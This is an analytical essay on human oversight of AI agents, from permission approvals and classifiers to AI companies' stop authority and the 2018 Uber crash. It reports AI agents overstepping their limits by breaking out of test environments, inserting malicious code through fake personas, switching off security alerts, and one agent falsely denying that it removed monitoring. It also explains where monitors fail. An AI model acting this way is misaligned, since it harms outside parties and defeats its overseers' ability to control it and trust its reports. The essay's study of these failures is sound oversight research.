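The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

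| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0 per cent, and the testers alone stopped 143. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, which is six more than the classifier alone.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate, which was already low, they would have stopped about 16. They did worse on these commands than overall, perhaps because whatever led the classifier to miss a command also made it look harmless to people.

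The figure of 943 also depends on the assumption that a refusal by either of them is final, which is not always true in the product. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but it may ask the user to approve the command, and the user then makes the final decision.

A classifier that refers suspicious actions to a person can stop only the ones that person refuses. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of the bad ones. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven bad ones,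 to the participant. That group blocked only 53.9 per cent of the bad actions.

### Fifty requests later

The testers in Anthropic's study stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue and with the laboratory finding that people who rarely see a problem stop expecting one, but some of it may have another cause. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show each planted command. If people who click quickly also get through more requests, those tested after 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) builds fatigue into a simulation, where sending reviewers more requests can let more harm through. But the testers' 17 per cent is already low, and at that rate even a reviewer who never tired would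 have let five in six dangerous commands through.

Yan's participants did far better than that, stopping about six bad actions in ten. They had only 18 decisions to make, each request described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad, so suspicion was often justified. In a coding session with one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, it almost never is. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each of these conditions helped.

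Yan's bad actions were also milder, and whether to allow them was partly a matter of taste. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. These participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. That is probably long enough to notice that the announcement would tell strangers the house is empty, but not to work out what a script does.

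### Approval rates

Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If 3 per cent of requests were bad, a reviewer who caught every bad one would approve 97 per cent, and so would a reviewer who refused 3 per cent at random and stopped only about 3 per cent of the bad ones.

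If fewer than 3 per cent of requests are bad, as seems likely, users must be refusing some harmless ones. They might want the agent to try another approach, or they might refuse a command they don't understand to be safe. The planted commands are much better evidence than the approval rate.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. Plans are easier to scrutinise because they are in ordinary language, they arrive before the agent has done much, and the user knows best whether they match what she wanted.

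However, a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy, incomplete or not what she prefers, and clumsy plans are much more common than dangerous commands. We would therefore expect her to reject plans more often than commands even if she paid the same attention to both. Nobody planted dangerous plans among the ordinary ones, so the share that users would catch is unknown. It could be high for plans that openly include deleting a database, but not for deletions that the agent decides on only later, when something in the plan has failed.

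These percentages count only the requests that reached a person. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation could therefore truthfully say that its developers must approve risky commands, even if many of them had changed their settings so that they never received a request.

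### Testers, customers and employees

The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment. They may also have assumed that a company running a study would not let them do real damage. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, which would be a failure to stop (a low *s*) rather than a failure to notice (a low *d*). The experiment recorded only the approval, so it can't distinguish the two failures.

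A developer whose own work is at stake would probably catch more than the testers did, because she knows which folder holds the invoices and would have to explain their disappearance. On the other hand, the testers knew that they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes are often subtler. Ordinary users are unlikely to catch anything close to 89 per cent, but the 13.6 per cent measured for those testers on that task is a poor estimate for an engineer guarding her own database.

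The classifier's 89 per cent also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, repeated across many testers, the 1,053 trials would be good evidence about people but much weaker evidence about the classifier, which might have recognised the same dozen commands each time. The experiment also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, though in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, it wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

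Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in a mode that lets the agent work for hours without stopping. It says that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25 per cent more code changes. It also designed the study and chose what to publish. Outside testers have examined the classifier, including Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo's artificial attacks got past the classifier 12 per cent of the time before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. The outside testing supports Anthropic's claims about the classifier, but not its claims about people.

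Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Serious harm meant anything roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they may not settle which mode is safer.

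Unlike the testers, these users had real projects to lose, but they had chosen their own mode. Developers who work on live systems have good reason to keep manual approval, and their agents' mistakes would be more serious in either mode. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so if the monitoring flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode would look safer than it was. The gap is consistent with the experiment but adds little further evidence.

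The classifier's results were worse in the company's earlier post. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent, trying to be helpful, had attempted something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

The company found some of these cases because an employee had refused the action, and the others because someone or something flagged it afterwards. So some of the nine misses may be dangerous actions that a person stopped. The sample can't show how often employees catch dangerous actions, because it leaves out any that nobody noticed. But it is a reason not to read too much into the six commands that the testers caught alone.

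In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Unlike any outside checker, human or machine, the user knows what she meant. The testers, who were working on tasks set by somebody else, had less of this knowledge than a real user would. If people have any advantage over the classifier, it is likely to be in knowing what they agreed to. Yan notes that deliberately ambiguous instructions also caused automated permission systems to make mistakes in a separate test, AmPermBench.

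Both of Anthropic's posts still advise people to check some actions themselves. The August post recommends this for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The earlier post says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully.

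This advice is reasonable if careful reviewers exist and differ a good deal from the testers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of Anthropic's customer stories, describes someone who may be such a reviewer. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each command by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. This way he reviews fewer commands, on systems he looks after, when he expects trouble. We can't tell from a marketing story how many bad commands he catches, and nobody seems to have measured this for engineers like him.

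### An open-source maintainer refuses

In July 2026 a person stopped a harmful step by an AI agent, in conditions very unlike those of a permission request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running an exercise to test the hacking abilities of several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

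In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a small network-scanning program called myNetwork. The program is open source, so anyone can propose changes, and a *maintainer* decides which to accept. AISI's staff were not approving each of the agent's steps. They noticed unusual traffic through general security monitoring on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Until then, the main human check on the agent's code was the maintainer, who did not know that an AI agent was involved.

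AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but in the fuller account in Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, an outsider noticed it first. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the proposed change while looking for open-source projects to improve his job prospects, and he posted a public warning. The agent replied under an invented name that the change was harmless. It then posed as a second person, an engineer in Germany, who agreed and urged the maintainer to accept the change.

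Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he had wrongly accused someone. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and rejected the change "for security reasons".

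Demir could see the problem but had no power over the project. The maintainer had that power but might not have seen the problem without him. Together they noticed the problem and stopped it. A developer reviewing a permission request alone has to do both.

The maintainer also had most of what Owen had. The maintainer could inspect the whole change and had a warning from someone with nothing to gain. No change could enter the project without the maintainer's consent, and only the fake accounts were pushing for a quick decision. By refusing, the project would lose only an update from a stranger. Most importantly, the maintainer hadn't given the agent its task and had no stake in seeing it finished.

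The agent would probably not have held back on its own. In follow-up tests that AISI published in October, its researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The model attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

One refusal is not enough to estimate how often people catch such changes. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If Demir had found the summer internship he was looking for, the maintainer might have received the same change without a warning.

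### The XZ Utils maintainer

Accounts that were probably fake had also put pressure on Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools found in most Linux systems. As far as anyone knows, the attackers were people. Collin had looked after the project for years, largely alone. From late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. In 2022 several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow, and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had limited capacity for it, partly because of his health.

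He gave Jia Tan more responsibility over the following months. By 2023 Jia Tan could add changes and publish new versions without asking him. Two versions that Jia Tan published, in February and March 2024, contained malicious code.

The maintainer of myNetwork had to judge one change from a stranger and could plainly see the evidence, while Collin had to judge a person. Collin could see a long record of competent work and a group of users who wanted the project to move faster. There was nothing harmful yet for him to find. By the time there was, he had already given away the decision, so nobody asked him to approve it, and he had no occasion to use the authority he still had to object.

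A developer who clicks "don't ask again" after fifty harmless commands makes a much smaller decision of the same kind. She too relies on past good behaviour to approve requests she hasn't seen, and she may be just as tired of being asked.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the malicious code in XZ Utils while measuring a database's performance, not while reviewing the code. He noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and looked for the reason.

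## Who can stop a training run or a release at an AI company

Andres Freund found the malicious code in XZ Utils by luck, since nobody had assigned him to look for it. To depend less on luck, the companies that build the most capable AI models have some people start work on a model and others judge whether it is safe, and they give a smaller group the power to stop its training or release.

The largest of these decisions are whether to start or continue a *training run*, the long computation that produces a new model, and whether to release that model. A company can halt a run at any time and withdraw a released model, but it can't undo what the model has already done. Agents now act on real computers during training, so a run can do irreversible harm before anyone has to decide on a release.

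### Who launches, who reviews and who decides

At OpenAI, researchers start the jobs that make up a training run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any research job in which AI agents act must have an approved safety case. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The researcher who launches the job only carries out the decision, and the people who could refuse the job should have read the safety case before the launch.

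OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for several senior managers to review each training run's safety case and for each of them to have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. These reviewers should include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case, and for any incidents, in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

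Giving three managers a veto protects less than it seems to if all three read the same document. If the team that wants the run also writes the safety case and leaves out a danger, every reviewer is likely to miss it for the same reason Ruth missed the invoices. The head of safety probably has the least to lose by refusing, because the other two are also responsible for getting research done.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before the company's own staff use a newly trained model for real work, and another before the public gets it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. So the group that studies the evidence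 most closely can only advise, and the executives who decide are also responsible for the company's income.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the clearest example of a body outside the product chain that can refuse a release. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns had been met. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a more profit-oriented structure (Fortune, 2025). Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever delayed a release. It is also unclear how many decisions reach the committee. In its November document, OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be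 reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so some decisions might be seen by neither.

Most of the evidence for a release decision comes from the company itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes tests before deployment that measure how close a model has come to certain dangerous abilities, such as letting a small organisation automate attacks on fairly well-defended computers. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence it has. If too much risk remains, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It may consult outside experts, but it doesn't have to. For models that only staff use, the framework applies only in some cases, and only to the risk that a model will get round the people overseeing it.

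*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists companies' commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the company has suitable safeguards, and their plans for internal and external oversight. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether to deploy a model based on a report about its abilities. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. This gave the Trust time to object, but the release did not require its consent. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, internal councils judged whether the safety case was good enough for a general release.

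### Testing before a release date

The people who decide on a release can only consider what testers have had time to find. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities, down from several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

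OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is a fair answer for existing tests, since a computer can run a thousand known questions overnight, but it is less convincing for failures that nobody has thought to test for. A tester with six days can report only the problems found in that time, and an executive who reads "no serious problems found" may not ask how long anyone looked. An executive who misses a problem this way makes an error of omission, relying on the test results as an operator relies on an automated aid.

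OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some employees use a model built to work on its own for long periods, and that the model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. In one case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

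Staff use before release is a good further test of a model because employees give it tasks that no test designer would have thought of. But it also exposes the company and other people to whatever the earlier tests missed. At this stage, a model at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a company reviews a model carefully only when deciding whether to release it, the review comes too late to prevent harm during staff use.

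Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required stronger evidence before it moves a model forward, which it says slows its releases. It gave up a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had shown more deception in internal tests than earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

### The stops of 2026

The cancelled launch was one of several times OpenAI stopped valuable work in 2026. The largest stoppage came after its agents broke out of a closed test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first responses.

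| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff access to a long-running model | Failures during staff use |
| July | Model output for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Announced in August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run until further notice | The break-in, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous as a hacker |
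| September | The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception in internal tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet |

OpenAI's pause of some frontier AI training in August is good evidence that somebody at the company has the authority to halt expensive work and is willing to use it. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the pause as keeping a commitment to step in when models advance faster than the company can make them safe. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and who took it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a well-loved model even though this slowed its own research. Thezvi praises the decision but doubts that a company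 can go on indefinitely catching models' attempts to escape while the models get better at them.

Several of the stops came after the harm had occurred. The agents had already broken into Hugging Face when OpenAI paused its research runs, and the September agent had already reached the internet. The cancelled launch and the part of the August decision based on Astra's hacking ability are better examples of a real check, because test results led the company to hold something back before it caused harm.

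The known stops also don't show what share of dangerous steps gets caught, because some went ahead and nobody knows how many. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending got into an Australian government health portal without authorisation. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. By then it was too late for anyone at the company to veto the step. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI also told dozens of other organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

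Someone who has to stop a single run in the middle of the night has much less information than the executives had when they ordered the August pause after weeks of investigation.

### The alert of 20 September

In August, OpenAI said that its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

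Under the rule, people who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the run, so they don't need to prove that something is wrong. This is sensible because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, while waiting too long to pause may let an agent into somebody else's computers.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it sent questions to a public chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax. The quick alert let the team investigate during the run, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* treats this as a success. But the run also continued for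 more than two hours while someone at OpenAI knew that something might be wrong.

The August rule required a pause within about 50 minutes of the breach if the alert had top priority, but it may not have had it. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitoring system had sometimes underrated their seriousness. The company also found that after some alerts, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted was wrongly taken as a sign that it had not got out, although its requests had left the closed environment.

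A tired person could easily make the second mistake, because a log that ends in "no answer received" looks like a failed attempt. Such a log lowers the reviewer's *d*. The remedy is a plain statement, from a source other than the agent, of whether anything left the network.

OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access, and revised its procedures for stepping in. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

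The September guidelines add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This helps when an engineer is asleep or their phone is dead. It would probably have made no difference on 20 September, because a person was looking at the alert within minutes. The rule checks only that someone has acknowledged the alert, which takes a click. Deciding what the alert meant took most of an afternoon's worth of attention.

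### A stop within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to its model. Each time the job requests output from the model, the computers that run the model check with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once somebody withdraws that permission, the job gets no more output. The rest of its program may keep running, but it can't choose new actions without the model.

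According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, an intervention takes effect at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene. The delay arises because the computers store recent permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room breaks down, model output stops. The mechanism also doesn't depend on the researcher's own code, which might have a faulty stop button or none.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that either a researcher or a monitoring system at OpenAI can order a job stopped, so a person isn't always needed. A person matters most when the monitoring system refers an uncertain case to them for judgment.

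That person gets a case that other AI systems have put together. Simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns inside the model, then reviewer models read its reasoning and check its tool use, and investigating agents examine the full record. This is much better than the note Ruth received, because the agent under suspicion doesn't write the summary. But the responder may see only what the investigating agents pass on, and has to trust their account of a record that may be far too long to read in half an hour.

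A researcher knows her own job far better than an on-call engineer does, so she can tell whether a strange command makes sense for the experiment when the engineer may not. But, like Ruth, she wants the job finished. It seems wise to let either the researcher or the engineer stop a job without the other's agreement.

The 35 seconds don't include the time people spend deciding whether to give the order. If the responders in September spent most of their two and a half hours working out what had happened, Control Room would have saved them very little time. The 35 seconds also matter more when a job runs many agents. 日本時事新聞 mentions a research project in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. If each agent took an action every ten seconds, together they could take another 35,000 actions between the order and the stop. Nobody could approve so many one at a time,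 so people can only be on the loop of such a job.

The alerts that responders depend on appear to have improved. OpenAI replayed the record of July's Hugging Face break-in with its newer monitoring in place. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. That would leave plenty of time for a careful decision. But OpenAI built the new monitoring after studying this incident, so the replay is a weaker test than an unfamiliar attack would be. CIOL notes that the company has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how often a false alarm led it to do so. Without those numbers, it's hard to tell whether responders have started to ignore the alerts.

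### "Don't send any messages"

All these arrangements depend on the alerts reaching someone. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents, while working for employees, had weakened the monitoring.

On 3 October an OpenAI employee asked an agent to write test tasks based on feedback colleagues had posted in Slack, and told it not to send any messages about the work. According to Engadget, the agent used this instruction as its reason for switching off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team.

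The employee presumably wanted to avoid bothering colleagues, and is unlikely to have had alerts to the security team in mind, even though an alert is literally a message. Anthropic's classifier made a similar mistake when it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. In both cases, a record of the conversation would contain an instruction that seems to cover the action, though the person who gave it had never considered that action.

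The agent carried out this step by itself and nobody showed it to the employee, so the employee neither oversaw the action nor performed it. The alerts also existed to protect the company from agents like this one. Even clear and deliberate approval from the employee shouldn't have been enough, since the decision belonged to the security team. A company can avoid relying on how the agent interprets an instruction by excluding the monitoring from every employee's ordinary permissions.

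Three days later, a different agent removed OpenAI's monitoring from a program while moving it to a new system. When the employee using the agent asked about this, it falsely said that it had not removed the monitoring. The employee had only the agent's answer to go on. Checking the program itself would have shown that the monitoring was gone.

Neither case led to a break-in anywhere else. OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder for agents to disable and was investigating whether its agents tend to evade it. Both models were already available to the public, so they had passed whatever review came before release. A failure that happens once in many thousands of tasks could easily escape even a careful review, so passing one is a poor reason to watch a model less closely afterwards.

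### Outside assessors and competitors

In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from within. They can see some unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and source code, and talk to the researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine how OpenAI monitors its largest reinforcement learning run.

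Their access gives them information that the company's executives lack, from people who don't need the model to ship. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

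The assessors' main power is to publish. A report that comes out after four months may change the next run, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether to stop the current one. California, which sued OpenAI in the same month, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is right, an employee with a formal veto would have reason to hesitate before using it.

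Even executives who want to stop have to consider their competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it lost ground by pausing training, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry has shared requirements that outsiders enforce. In an essay quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

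Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any security incident. Reviewers have a better chance to refuse at a company that can wait six weeks when nothing has gone wrong than at one that stops only after a break-in.

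## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

The safety driver of a self-driving test car may have two or three seconds to decide whether to take over, while an on-call team at OpenAI has half an hour to decide whether an alert is false. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was a human on the loop, which means that the system drove and her job was to watch the road and take over if it failed.

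The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

### From detection to impact

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was traveling at 44 miles per hour.

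| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Vasquez had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling in the next lane | The car came out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | |
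| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling in the next lane | |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and held back the brakes |
| About 1 | | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alert sounded |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

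The sensors tracked Herzberg all the way across the road, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the system to wait one second when avoiding a collision required hard braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the driver got no signal that it had begun. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. When Vasquez heard the alert, the car was about 12 feet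 from Herzberg.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together.

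### What Uber asked of the driver

Uber instructed Vasquez to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet. It banned phone use at the wheel and could fire people for it. Its training covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummy pedestrians.

She also had much of what Owen had. She could take control at once by braking or steering, without asking anyone. She could see the road, so her information didn't depend on the software, and investigators found that the streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A safety driver might have spent some of that time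 waiting to see whether the car would slow down by itself, which an ordinary driver doesn't have to do.

But video shows that Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A driver with full authority to brake may have an *s* close to 1, but her *d* is close to zero while she is looking down.

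Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone. The streaming records can't show which phone she was looking at, but in both versions she was looking at a phone instead of the road.

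Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. After a tablet made logging easier, the company gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), the change came less than five months before the crash, and other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

A second person might not have spotted Herzberg, since pairs of students in Skitka's study caught no more errors than students working alone. But a colleague in the next seat would have noticed that the driver kept looking at a phone. The NTSB saw the second person partly as a way to remind the driver of her responsibilities.

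With the second person gone, only a camera monitored the driver, and supervisors rarely reviewed its footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the real number may have been much higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

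### The Board's findings

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than a thousand people but had no safety division. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. The Board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

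Arizona treated the presence of a person in the car as a safeguard in itself. From March 2018, developers had to confirm in writing that their cars met certain basic requirements if they tested them with nobody inside. They had to submit nothing if somebody was in the car, and nobody at the state asked what that person could see or how long they could stay alert.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, invited developers to submit safety reports but didn't require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The Board recommended that the regulator require the reports and assess them, including how each developer keeps its drivers attentive.

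### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why such a job is likely to go badly, using examples mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't. The operator then has to monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person, and take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. The skills needed to take over also fade from lack of use.

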